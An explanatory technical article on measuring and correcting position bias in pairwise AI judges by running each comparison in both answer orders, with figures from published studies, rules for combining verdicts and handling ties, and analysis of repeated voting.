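# Auditing the accuracy of AI judges by running each comparison in both orders

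## What a pairwise judge is and how position bias distorts its accuracy

An AI judge is a language model that assesses the output of other models. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two candidate answers and picks the better one. Developers use AI judges because human raters are slow and expensive. But the order in which the answers appear can sway the judge's choice. A both-order audit measures how often this happens by showing the judge every pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and comparing the two verdicts.

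Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of using language models as judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted to score chatbots on MT-bench, a set of 80 mostly open-ended questions with follow-ups, for which a simple answer key is of little use. GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as human raters agreed with one another. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how judges are now also used to supply the reward from which a model learns in training, and to select the best of several drafts when a model is in use. In an oversight scheme called AI safety via debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner, in the hope that true claims are easier to defend than false ones.

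A judge's accuracy is the share of pairs on which it picks the better answer, so measuring it requires pairs for which the better answer is already known. Blind guessing scores 50%. A mathematics problem has a definite solution, but a preference label only records which answer somebody liked more. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, warn that some of the "rejected" answers in their preference data may be as good as the chosen ones. A judge that picks one of those answers is still marked wrong.

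### Slots, flips and the four outcomes

A slot is the place, first or second, in which the judge sees an answer. Position bias is a tendency to choose an answer because of its slot. A flip occurs when the judge prefers a different answer after the two answers swap slots. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) defines the term the same way. Position bias is a tendency over many pairs, so a single flip is weak evidence of it. Many models give varying replies to an identical prompt, and some flips come from that variation.

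Suppose the question is how many days February has in 2028, and the candidate answers are "29", which is right, and "28". If the judge must pick one answer in each run, two runs have four possible outcomes.

| "29" in the first slot | "29" in the second slot | Outcome | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| picks "29" | picks "29" | right in both orders | r |
| picks "28" | picks "28" | wrong in both orders | w |
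| picks "29" | picks "28" | first slot both times | f |
| picks "28" | picks "29" | second slot both times | s |

The four shares sum to 1 over a whole set of pairs. The judge picks the same answer in both orders for the pairs in r and w, and switches answers for the pairs in f and s, the flips.

### How the placement of right answers changes the score

A hypothetical judge that ignores the answers and always picks the first slot has f = 1. Its score on 200 pairs depends only on the order of the answers. The judge scores 100% if the right answer comes first in every pair, 0% if the right answer always comes second, and 50% if 100 pairs are arranged each way.

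Most real judges are less extreme. Let r = 0.60, w = 0.10, f = 0.25 and s = 0.05. The judge scores 85% (r + f) when the right answer is always first and 65% (r + s) when it is always second. As *Will the Judge Flip?* points out, exactly one of the two verdicts on a flipping pair is correct, so swapping the answers need not lower overall accuracy. With balanced placement, this judge scores 75%. A judge that never flips and is wrong on a quarter of the pairs would also score 75%, so shuffling the answers removes the distortion from the average but does not reveal the bias.

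Published test data can have this flaw. CALM, a benchmark of twelve biases in AI judges, always shows the better answer first, so a judge that favors the first answer would look accurate. When Lukassen and colleagues reused the data, they had to reorder the answers so that the better one came first in only half of the items.

Position bias can also distort scores on multiple-choice tests. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the correct option for every question in MMLU, a large test of general knowledge, in position A, then in B, C and D. With five worked examples in the prompt, the score of the small model Qwen3-1.7B fell by 56.9 points when the correct option moved from A to B. The score of the much larger GPT-5.2 varied by only 2.2 points across the four positions.

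### The measurements of 2023

*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (May 2023) measured how win rates changed with answer order. When GPT-4 compared answers from Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot, with answers from ChatGPT, Vicuna won 51.3% of the comparisons from the first slot and 23.8% from the second. When ChatGPT itself was the judge, the bias was much larger and favored the second slot, with Vicuna winning 2.5% from the first slot and 82.5% from the second. A developer who used ChatGPT as the judge and ran only one order could have reported Vicuna as either much worse or much better than ChatGPT. Verdicts conflicted much less often when Vicuna was compared with Alpaca-13B. The paper suggests that the difference in quality between those two models was too large for position bias to change the result.

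Zheng and colleagues chose pairs with almost no difference in quality. They had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question in MT-bench twice, at a setting that makes its output vary, and asked three judges to compare the two answers in both orders.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first slot | Favoured the second slot | Unusable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
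| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |

Neither answer in these pairs was labeled correct, so the first column of figures corresponds to r and w together, and the next two correspond to f and s. The match is rough because the prompt also allowed ties. The sizes of the figures also need careful interpretation, because Zheng and colleagues report that even people could not always tell the answers apart, and a judge that cannot tell them apart may well choose by position.

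Part of Claude-v1's position bias was a preference for whichever answer was labelled "Assistant A". When Zheng and colleagues renamed the two assistants in the prompt, its consistency rose to 56.2%, and it now favoured the second slot (28.7%) more often than the first (11.2%). Renaming barely changed GPT-4's results, but three worked examples of good judgments raised its consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%. The researchers still left the examples out of their main experiments, partly because of the cost and partly because a more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate.

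The two papers report position bias in opposite directions. GPT-3.5 strongly favoured the first answer on MT-bench, while ChatGPT, which ran on a GPT-3.5 model at the time, favoured the second answer even more strongly in the Vicuna comparison. The prompts and answer pairs differed, so a bias measured in one set-up cannot safely be used to correct the same judge's scores in another.

### How large the effect is in recent judges

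In December 2025 Feng and colleagues tested three small or inexpensive models on 1,120 pairs and counted how often the verdict in one order failed to mirror the verdict in the other. The inconsistency rate was 76.2% for Llama3-8B-Instruct, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. The rate includes pairs where the judge declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other. It also combines position bias with random variation. Random variation alone probably doesn't explain the Llama figure, because a judge that drew one of three verdicts at random, with the same odds in either order, would be inconsistent on at most two thirds of pairs on average.

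Stronger models did better, but even GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, the best judges Feng and colleagues tested, failed to hold a stable preference in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. All the candidate answers in those cases came from a single capable model. Judges also compare such answers when they supply training rewards or select among drafts, so position bias is worst in these uses.

Lukassen and colleagues give the most direct comparison of older and newer judges. In October 2026 they gave the same 439 preference pairs to two models from the 2024 generation and five from 2026, with a prompt that told every judge to ignore the order. They also sent each original prompt a second time unchanged to measure how many verdicts change by chance, and subtracted that share from the share that changed when the order was reversed.

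| Judge | Verdicts changed by the swap | After subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% | 37 points |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 21 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15% | 6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7% | 3 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5% | 3 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4% | 1 point |

They conclude that position bias has almost disappeared from the language-model judges of 2026. The conclusion is well supported for these pairs, since old and new judges saw the same material. It may not apply to pairs as close as those of Zheng or Feng, where even good judges have less basis for choosing.

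The same study found the bias at full strength in a newer kind of judge. A typed decision model returns a probability for each allowed answer and writes no text, which makes it much cheaper to run. Swapping the answers changed between 8% and 24% of verdicts, depending on which of the eight models was tested. Some of these are language models retrained for the purpose, such as Clef, which is built on Qwen3.8-27B. Clef's excess over chance was 14 points, compared with 6 for the original model. The results don't show whether the retraining, the form of the request or the missing explanation was responsible. The probabilities show which verdicts are fragile. Across most of the study's bias tests combined, including those for position, 30% of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 changed, compared with 3% of those given with more than 0.9.

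*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures how far a judge leans towards one slot, not how often it flips. It takes the share of verdicts that go to the first slot, over both orders, and reports that share's distance from one half. The distance was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B. When the judge picks the same answer in both orders, each slot gets one verdict, so without ties this measure is half the difference between f and s. For Qwen 3 8B that difference is about 38 percentage points. A judge with f = s = 0.20 would score zero while flipping on 40% of pairs, so a value near zero rules out a lean to one side but not frequent flips.

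Some judges favour the second slot, whereas those in the MT-bench test mostly favoured the first. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) showed three models 27,734 pairs of answers, in random order, to questions without an objectively correct answer. Human raters had preferred the second answer almost exactly half the time. GPT-5.1 chose it 53.1% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 52.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 61.2%. By the earlier arithmetic, s exceeds f by about 22 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the slot must have decided its verdict on at least that share of pairs. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts in 908 comparisons, choosing the second slot both times in 794 of them and the first slot both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such comparisons, choosing the second slot both times in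 68 and the first in 38. The rest followed neither pattern.

The evidence is mixed on whether longer reasoning removes position bias. Li and colleagues found that models that reason at length before answering multiple-choice questions are almost unaffected by position. *Reliability without Validity* predicted that three reasoning judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, would all score below 0.05 on its measure of position bias, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 0.038. The results may differ because choosing between two whole answers is often a closer call than finding the one correct option in four.

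### An order effect among human judges

People appear to have the same weakness. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, recruited 369 people online to judge debates that language models had written about detective stories. Each participant read one debate, in which one side accused the true culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and then named the guilty party. Participants were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style of argument, which was the study's main subject. In the 72 judgments of debates without manipulation, the gap was wider, at 75% against 32%.

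The study's design cannot establish that speaking order caused the gap between 63% and 41%, though Liu and colleagues read it as a substantial order effect. Such an effect would be serious for a training method that relies on human verdicts. The study used only four stories, and each kept the same speaking order throughout. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories, which happened to be the two easiest, and second in the other two. Accuracy ranged from 72% on the easiest story to 29% on the hardest, so differences between the stories could explain some or all of the gap. Separating the effects of order and difficulty would have required debates on the same story with the speakers exchanged.

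## Running both orders and combining the verdicts

A language model, unlike a person, can judge the same pair afresh with the order swapped, because a new call has no memory of the last one. Checking both orders therefore takes one extra call per pair.

*SciTrue* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when its team ran each comparison in only one order. The team was competing in a contest to check scientific claims against tables and figures. Most claims in the data appear twice, once with the original evidence, which supports the claim, and once with a slightly altered copy, which does not. Where their main system was unsure, they showed both versions to Claude Opus 4.8 and asked which one supported the claim. The method seemed to reach 96.9% on the development data, but the data file listed the supporting version first in every pair, and the model had seen the images in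 that order. Claude was right about 97% of the time when the supporting version came first and 82% of the time when it came second.

The first figure is r + f and the second is r + s. If both cover the same pairs, f exceeds s by 15 points. Claude was wrong on only 3% of pairs in the original order, so s can be at most 3%. That puts r, the share of pairs on which Claude picked the right evidence in both orders, between 79% and 82%, well below 97%. Bao and colleagues kept the method out of their main result and reported it separately, with a label. They write that the proper version would ask in both orders and commit to an answer only if the two verdicts agree.

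### The procedure

1. Choose the pairs and record the right answer to each before making any calls. Keep that record, and anything that hints at it, out of the prompt.
2. Send the judge two separate requests for each pair, identical except for the order of the answers.
3. Translate each verdict from a slot into an answer. In the February example, "first" means "29" in one request and "28" in the other.
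4. Deal with ties and unreadable outputs by rules written down in advance.
5. Combine the two verdicts into one result for the pair, and save both originals.

Each order needs its own request because a judge that can see its earlier verdict may repeat it. Labels such as "Assistant A" normally stay in the same position when the answers are swapped, so finding out whether a judge favors the label or the position takes another run with different labels, as with Claude-v1 on MT-bench.

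The two requests should also run close together in time. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) had 18 judges compare 1,850 pairs in both orders. One judge, a typed decision model called JEV, changed 7 of its 350 verdicts on one test set between two rounds of data collection. An audit that ran one order in each round would have counted such changes as flips.

Software mistakes can look like position bias or hide it. If a programmer forgets to translate the verdicts from slots back to answers, a judge that always picks the right answer will appear to flip on every pair, because that answer changes slots, while a judge that always picks the first slot will appear perfectly stable. If the translation works but the swap fails, both requests show the same order, and a judge that consistently picks the same answer will be recorded as flipping. In *What Proves You Wrong*, a comparison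 of research proposals written by four models, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) automatically checked that the two proposals had changed places before using any reversed request.

Wang and colleagues also treat the pair, rather than the single verdict, as the unit of analysis. They had 2,400 verdicts on 1,200 pairs. The two verdicts on a pair concern the same material, so treating them as independent observations would double the apparent sample size.

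### Ties and unreadable outputs

Sometimes a judge returns no usable verdict because a required field is missing, the label is not permitted, or the service fails before replying. Counting every such pair as a flip makes technical failures look like effects of order.

Li, Miao and colleagues calculated flip rates both ways. The figures below are for JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs that Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built from questions with checkable answers.

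| Judge | Pairs with two readable verdicts | Flip rate if unreadable pairs count as flips | Flip rate if they are left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 263 | 30.9% | 8.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 337 | 27.7% | 24.9% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 331 | 26.3% | 22.1% |
| JEV | 350 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 350 | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Qwen3.6 has the highest flip rate of the five on one count and a lower rate than JEV on the other. Its main problem on these pairs was failing to produce verdicts in the required form, or at all. Leaving out the unreadable pairs can also bias the result, since the remaining pairs may be easier. In a single order, Qwen3.6 scored 72.3% on JudgeBench with failures counted as errors and 87.5% with failures left out. It is safest to publish the number of unreadable pairs next to the flip rate among readable ones.

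Li, Miao and colleagues count unreadable outputs as errors when they measure accuracy. They retry a request only when the connection fails or the service refuses it for exceeding a rate limit, and they stop after three attempts. Not retrying malformed replies makes sense if the judge's output will feed an automatic system, where a malformed reply is a failure.

Silently replacing an unreadable verdict with a default can do more damage than recording it as missing. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, paired judges for structured debates about which answer was better. When their software could not read a judge's opening verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A. They had not saved the raw replies, so they could not tell how often this happened, and they warn readers not to attribute the large gains they saw to the debates. In a both-order audit, the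 same default would always record a vote for the first slot, so a judge with many unreadable replies would seem to have a strong position bias.

Anyone running the audit must also decide whether to let the judge declare a tie. A tie is never the correct verdict when exactly one answer is right, but a judge forced to choose between equally good answers has little to go on except the slot. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on 336 pairs of translations that human raters had called equal. Forced to choose, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the first slot 385 times and the second 287 times over both orders. With ties allowed, it picked the first slot 220 times and the second 199 times, and declared 253 ties. Qwen3-Next-80B favoured the second slot when forced to choose, picking it 363 times and the first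 309 times. With ties allowed, that lean vanished, with 318 choices for the second slot and 322 for the first. Because Qwen declared only 32 ties and chose the first slot more often than before, the new wording of the prompt must have changed some of its other verdicts too.

When a judge can return a tie, small changes to the prompt can change how often it does. Across three slightly different prompts, the share of ties from Gemini 2.5 Flash ranged from 12.4% to 37.6%. Audits that allow ties are therefore hard to compare unless they use the same prompt wording.

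### Rules for combining two verdicts

Zheng and colleagues declare a win only if the judge prefers the same answer in both orders, and otherwise declare a tie. They call this the conservative approach. It suits the open-ended questions of MT-bench, where two answers can be equally good and a tie between two chatbots is informative.

Zheng and colleagues' rule, which requires the same winner in both orders, may leave many comparisons without a winner. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of models that judge edited images, notes that the rule filters out unstable verdicts without resolving them. One of its judges, Qwen3.5, reversed its verdict on 60.9% of pairs when the images were swapped, compared with 10.5% when the same request was repeated. Under the rule, such a judge could pick a winner on at most 39% of pairs. The study also describes a more lenient version that counts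 a preference in one order and a tie in the other as a win, but leaves opposite preferences unresolved.

Tan and colleagues adopted the lenient treatment of ties for JudgeBench. If the judge prefers an answer in one order and declares a tie in the other, they count that answer as its choice. If it reverses its preference or declares two ties, they mark the pair as an error. Every JudgeBench pair contains one objectively correct answer and one incorrect one, so they reason that a judge that contradicts itself is either guessing or unable to tell the answers apart, and should get no credit. A judge that must always pick one answer gets credit only for pairs it judges correctly in both orders.

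The rule is less fair when only some judges may declare ties. Suppose two judges both pick the right answer when it comes first but are undecided when it comes second. The judge with a tie option declares a tie in the second case and gets full credit. The other has to choose, picks the wrong answer and gets no credit. Scores under this rule are therefore comparable only between judges that had the same options.

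In a method they call order folding, Wang and colleagues combine the two verdicts on each pair into one case. A case is "stable" if both orders give the same winner and "sensitive" if the winner reverses or either verdict is a tie. Of their 1,200 pairs, 950 were stable and 250 were sensitive. They rank the four models on the stable cases alone and report the sensitive ones separately because, they argue, averaging would hide which comparisons the judge could not settle.

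Sensitive cases made up 72 of the 200 comparisons between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two best models, but only 16 of the 200 between GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the weakest. So the judge was least stable where the models were closest, and leaving out the sensitive cases makes a close contest look more one-sided. GPT-5.2 won 90 of its stable comparisons with Claude and lost 38, a win rate of 70%. If each of the 72 sensitive cases counts as half a win, the rate falls to 63%.

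When Wang and colleagues scored the order-sensitive cases as ties, the ranking stayed the same in all 10,000 random resamplings of the data. When they assigned every such case in the way most damaging to the ranking, the order within the top two and within the bottom two could change, but the top two stayed ahead of the bottom two. No proposal in this study has a known right answer, so a stable case shows only that the judge's preference did not depend on order.

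The table compares the three rules for a pair in which one answer is known to be right. The order of the two verdicts within each row does not matter.

| The two verdicts | Zheng and colleagues | Tan and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| right, right | win | correct | stable |
| right, tie | tie | correct | sensitive |
| right, wrong | tie | error | sensitive |
| tie, tie | tie | error | sensitive |
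| wrong, tie | tie | error | sensitive |
| wrong, wrong | loss | error | stable |

Some uses, such as selecting the best of several drafts, need a winner every time. The simplest remedy is to settle each reversal with a coin toss. Half the tosses come out right on average, so the expected accuracy is r + (f + s)/2. A single call in a random order gives the same expected accuracy with half as many calls. Zheng and colleagues mention random placement as a more aggressive alternative, which works if the number of comparisons is large. But a single call does not show whether the verdict depends on the order, whereas running both orders records each reversal before the coin toss settles it.

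The toss should be reproducible, and it must not depend on how the data are stored. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a study of panels of AI judges, breaks tied votes with a fixed calculation on the item's number and the sequence of votes, so anyone who reruns the analysis gets the same result. The study also found an accidental, undocumented tie-break in ChaosNLI, a published dataset with 100 human labels per item. When two labels tied, the software kept whichever it read first. Flipping all 28 affected labels changed the panel's accuracy by at most 0.7 points. In the SciTrue data, where the right answer always came first, a tie-break that kept the first answer would have been right every time.

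### Averaging probabilities

A judge that reports probabilities makes another tie-break possible. Li, Miao and colleagues take the probability that the judge gives to answer A in each order and average the two. If p₁(A, B) is the probability of the first slot when A comes first, and p₁(B, A) is the probability of the first slot when B comes first, then

average probability of A = ½ [p₁(A, B) + 1 − p₁(B, A)].

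The answer with the higher average probability across the two orders wins. Suppose the judge compares "29" with "28" and gives "29" a probability of 0.90 when it comes first and 0.40 when it comes second. Its verdicts conflict, because it picks "29" in the first order and "28" in the second. But the average for "29" is 0.65, so "29" wins. The judge preferred "29" in one order more strongly than it preferred "28" in the other, and counting verdicts would ignore that difference.

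The verdict can depend on when the two orders are averaged. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) distinguishes between combining the orders before and after reducing each set of probabilities to a single judgment. In the February example, reducing first leaves one vote for each answer, while averaging first gives a winner. The two methods give the same result if the single judgment is a mean score, but they can differ if it is a median or the most likely score. The paper also describes a complication for judges that score both answers in one reply. Such a judge writes the second score with the first already in its context, so the two scores are not independent. Running both orders at least means that each answer is scored first once.

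The gains in accuracy have been small. JEV's accuracy over the 1,850 pairs rose from 89.9% to 90.6%. After Li, Miao and colleagues corrected for the number of judges they tested, only Gemini 3 Flash improved significantly, by 6.1 points on 270 JudgeBench pairs. They conclude that averaging makes verdicts more robust but is not a source of accuracy.

Averaging the two orders can change the result only on pairs where the judge flips, and JEV flipped on 95 pairs, about 5% of the total. With the answers in random order, a single call already gets about half of those pairs right, so even a perfect tie-break would have added less than 3 percentage points to accuracy.

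In one exception, Qwen3.6's score fell 3.2 points with averaging, again because of unreadable output. An average needs two usable replies, so 67 pairs that Qwen3.6 had judged correctly in the original order became errors when the swapped request failed. A fallback rule, such as using the one readable verdict, would have avoided this drop but left that verdict's position bias uncorrected.

For many judges, averaging the two orders improves the confidence attached to a verdict more than the verdict itself. If a judge is 95% sure of the first slot in both orders, each response averages 50%, which is fair because the judge's preference followed position. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the judges that were overconfident when their verdicts flipped. Averaging barely changed its accuracy, but the chance that a randomly chosen error had lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct verdict rose from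 82% to 91%. This makes it easier to identify doubtful pairs and pass them to a stronger judge.

### Why two verdicts seldom need a majority vote

Two verdicts have a majority only when they agree, so "majority vote", the term developers often use for combining several verdicts, is misleading when there are only two. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) gives an example with a panel of three judges. With any one judge removed, the other two either agreed or tied, and the removed judge alone decided every tie.

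A third call can't fairly break a tie between the two orders, because it has to repeat one of them. If a judge always picks the first slot, "29" wins by two votes to one when the third call shows "29" first, and "28" wins when it shows "28" first. The order of the third call alone decides the result. A fair vote needs the same number of calls in each order, so its total is always even and ties remain possible.

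When the judge can declare ties, a rule for combining them with wins can settle some pairs without further calls. Dadkhahi and colleagues code a preference for one answer as +1, for the other as −1 and a tie as 0, then take the rounded median of the two verdicts. A win and a tie therefore count as a win, as they do on JudgeBench. Opposite preferences still cancel out, and settling those pairs by voting requires running the judge more than once in each order.

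### Pooled votes and two-stage votes

Verdicts from repeated calls can be combined in two ways. A pooled vote takes the majority of all verdicts from both orders. *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking* (Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule and counts an even split as a tie. A two-stage vote first takes the majority within each order, then accepts the result only if both majorities favour the same answer.

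The two rules can treat the same verdicts very differently. Suppose that, for one pair, a judge picks the right answer with probability 0.95 when it comes first and 0.20 when it comes second. The judge runs five times in each order, and all the calls are independent.

| Rule | Right | No winner | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call per order, both must agree | 19.0% | 77.0% | 4.0% |
| Pooled vote, five calls per order | 57.5% | 34.1% | 8.4% |
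| Two-stage vote, five calls per order | 5.8% | 94.1% | 0.1% |

The pooled vote is right if at least six of the ten verdicts are right. On average 4.75 of the five verdicts are right in one order and one of the five in the other, which makes 5.75 in total, slightly more than half. The two-stage vote needs at least three right verdicts in each order. With the right answer in second place, that happens only 5.8% of the time. So one majority nearly always favours the right answer, the other usually favours the wrong one, and the vote abstains. (The pooled vote's 57.5% also happens to be the average of 0.95 and 0.20, but only by coincidence.)

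This judge picks the first answer 95% of the time when that answer is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong. It strongly favors the first slot, and its preference for the right answer shows only in the 15-point difference. The pooled vote cancels the position bias because each answer comes first in half the calls, so the small preference for the right answer decides the outcome. In the two-stage vote, each majority mostly reflects the position bias.

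The two rules' results differ more as the number of calls grows. With 25 calls per order, the pooled vote is right 93% of the time, while the two-stage vote abstains more than 99.9% of the time.

The pooled vote does well in that example because it amplifies the judge's small preference for the right answer, but it would amplify a small preference for the wrong one too. If the judge instead picks the right answer with probability 0.80 when it comes first and 0.05 when it comes second, it still usually picks the first slot but slightly prefers the wrong answer. The pooled vote is then wrong 57.5% of the time and right 8.4% of the time, and extra calls make it worse. The two-stage vote still abstains about 94% of the time. The pooled vote is better for someone who has to pick a winner and trusts the judge's slight preferences to be right more often than not. For an auditor who wants to know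 whether a preference survives the swap, the two-stage vote is better, because a pooled winner may have lost every count in one of the two orders.

Vardasbi and colleagues found a way to pool votes with fewer calls. They tested three unnamed models on five datasets, with up to 12 calls per order. On all but 0.7% to 6.3% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset, the verdict never changed in at least one of the two orders. They suggest that in that order the judge's preference and its position bias favor the same answer. Their method therefore makes one call in each order, stops if the two verdicts agree, and otherwise keeps adding one call in each order until the votes are no longer tied. This cut the number of calls by 81% on average and kept accuracy about the same. A version that also uses the judge's stated confidence cut calls by 87% but slightly lowered accuracy.

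Stopping early increases errors on some pairs. For the pair with probabilities 0.95 and 0.20, running all 24 calls gives the right answer 80% of the time, a tie 14% of the time and the wrong answer 6% of the time. The early-stopping rule would use about eight calls on average and be right 79% of the time. But it would be wrong 17% of the time, because it accepts the first agreement and so turns many ties into errors. This difference matters for an audit that treats ties as abstentions.

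### Repeating calls to a deterministic judge

All of these gains from repetition depend on verdicts that vary between calls. A deterministic judge always gives the same reply to the same request, so one call per order is enough. Making five calls per order would give a count of ten to nil if the two orders agree and five to five if they conflict, and more calls would not break the tie.

Some judges almost always give the same verdict when an identical request is repeated. JEV changed none of its verdicts in 96 repeated requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also changed none. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which tests JEV on political science data, repeating 493 pairwise requests unchanged gave the same winner 98.6% of the time. With such judges, money is better spent on comparing more pairs than on repeating identical requests.

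Fixing a judge's settings does not guarantee identical verdicts on repeated requests. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 ten times in each order on 80 questions. One judge gave ten identical verdicts on 92.5% of the questions in either order. The other did so on 82% in one order and 76% in the other. A short trial with repeated requests will show whether a judge varies enough for voting to have any effect.

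### What extra votes buy

Even when verdicts vary, the standard argument for voting may not apply. It assumes that each vote is more likely right than wrong and that the votes err independently, so that mistakes cancel out. Repeated calls to one judge use the same model and prompt, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

In July 2026, Yang and colleagues measured how much majority voting improves a judge's accuracy. They ran the small model Qwen3-1.7B repeatedly on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges, at a setting that makes its output vary. A single vote was right on 46.3% of pairs and a majority of three on 47.5%. A majority of five was right on 48.2%, a gain of 1.9 points over a single vote for five times as many runs.

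They also estimated how strongly the errors of repeated votes are correlated, on a scale from 0 for independent votes to 1 for votes that are always right or wrong together. For the Qwen3 models on LLMBar, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97. At that level, the judge nearly always gets almost every pair right or nearly always gets it wrong, so more votes almost always repeat the first. A formula that includes the correlation predicted the accuracy of their juries on LLMBar with a median error of 0.8 points, compared with 7.8 points when the votes were assumed to be independent.

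Qwen3-1.7B is right less than half the time, so majority voting would make it less accurate if its errors were independent. Five independent votes, each right with probability 0.463, would produce a correct majority only 43% of the time. Because the votes were correlated, the jury's accuracy stayed close to that of a single vote. For judges that are right more than half the time, the same correlation removes a gain that voting would otherwise produce.

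Using different models helps less than one might expect. Yang and colleagues found that juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports that the errors of nine judges overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. On RewardBench, a standard set of preference pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone scored 95.5%, better than the panel.

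Changing the answer order between calls is more promising than repeating the same order. In *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked two models to pick the most factually reliable of four answers to each of 300 questions. Their method shows the four answers in seven different orders and combines the resulting scores and rankings. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 86.00% to 91.33%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 86.33% to 89.67%.

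They then checked whether the extra calls alone could explain the improvement. The table compares accuracy from a single run of the method with accuracy from the same number of calls in a fixed order.

| Judge | Calls | Same order each time | Different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (86.00% with one call) | 3 | 86.67% | 89.33% |
| | 5 | 85.67% | 88.67% |
| | 7 | 86.00% | 89.33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (86.33% with one call) | 3 | 86.00% | 87.00% |
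| | 5 | 87.00% | 87.67% |
| | 7 | 86.67% | 88.00% |

Changing the order helped at every number of calls, while repeating one order brought no steady gain. The headline figures come from averaging three full runs, or 21 calls per question. A single run of seven calls gained only 3.33 points for GPT-5.4 and 1.67 for Claude. The evidence of improvement is stronger for GPT-5.4. In the main result, it improved on 21 questions and got worse on 5, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0025), while Claude improved on 17 and got worse on 7 (p = 0.064).

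Li, Miao and colleagues saw no such gain when they showed JEV four answers in four rotated orders. On average, JEV was right on 72% of questions in a single order, compared with 70% after averaging across the four orders. With only 100 questions, the two-point difference could easily be chance. JEV picked the same answer in all four orders for 87 of the questions, so averaging could help on at most the other 13.

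These results carry over only partly to pairwise judging, because two answers can appear in only two orders, compared with 24 for four answers. Every call after the second repeats an earlier order. Huang and colleagues tried a pairwise version on two sets of 100 JudgeBench pairs and gained about 3 points with each model. That version also has the judge answer the question itself and confirm the verdict against its answer before overriding the original choice, so the gain cannot be attributed to the swap alone.

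How votes are combined can matter as much as how many there are. A majority vote treats a five-to-four result the same as a nine-to-nil one. Dadkhahi and colleagues fitted a statistical model that uses both the margin and the number of ties, and tuned it on a small set of labelled examples. They took half the votes in each order and measured the average error on a scale where mistaking one winner for the other counts as 2 and wrongly calling or missing a tie counts as 1. On a test of factual accuracy, going from 4 to 12 votes raised the majority vote's error from 0.615 to 0.647 but lowered the fitted model's error from 0.487 to 0.451. The additional votes therefore contained useful information that the majority vote did not capture.

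Vardasbi and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off at about 24 calls per pair, and many judges will reach that point much sooner. A trial on part of the data can show whether voting is worth the extra calls. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) used a set of measurement calls to choose between a single call and a vote, then tested the choice on 120 new items, where the chosen strategy beat the other. According to the same study, the value of consistency depends on the voting rule and the penalty for abstaining, so both should be settled before the trial.

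## The scores an audit yields and what chance gives

One call in each order is enough to calculate most of the scores that audits report. The same verdicts can look poor on one score and good on another. The table uses the judge from the earlier example, with r = 0.60, w = 0.10, f = 0.25 and s = 0.05.

| Score | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the right answer first | r + f | 85% |
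| Accuracy with the right answer second | r + s | 65% |
| Order-averaged accuracy | r + (f + s)/2 | 75% |
| Strict accuracy | r | 60% |
| Agreement rate | r + w | 70% |
| Accuracy on agreed pairs | r/(r + w) | 86% |

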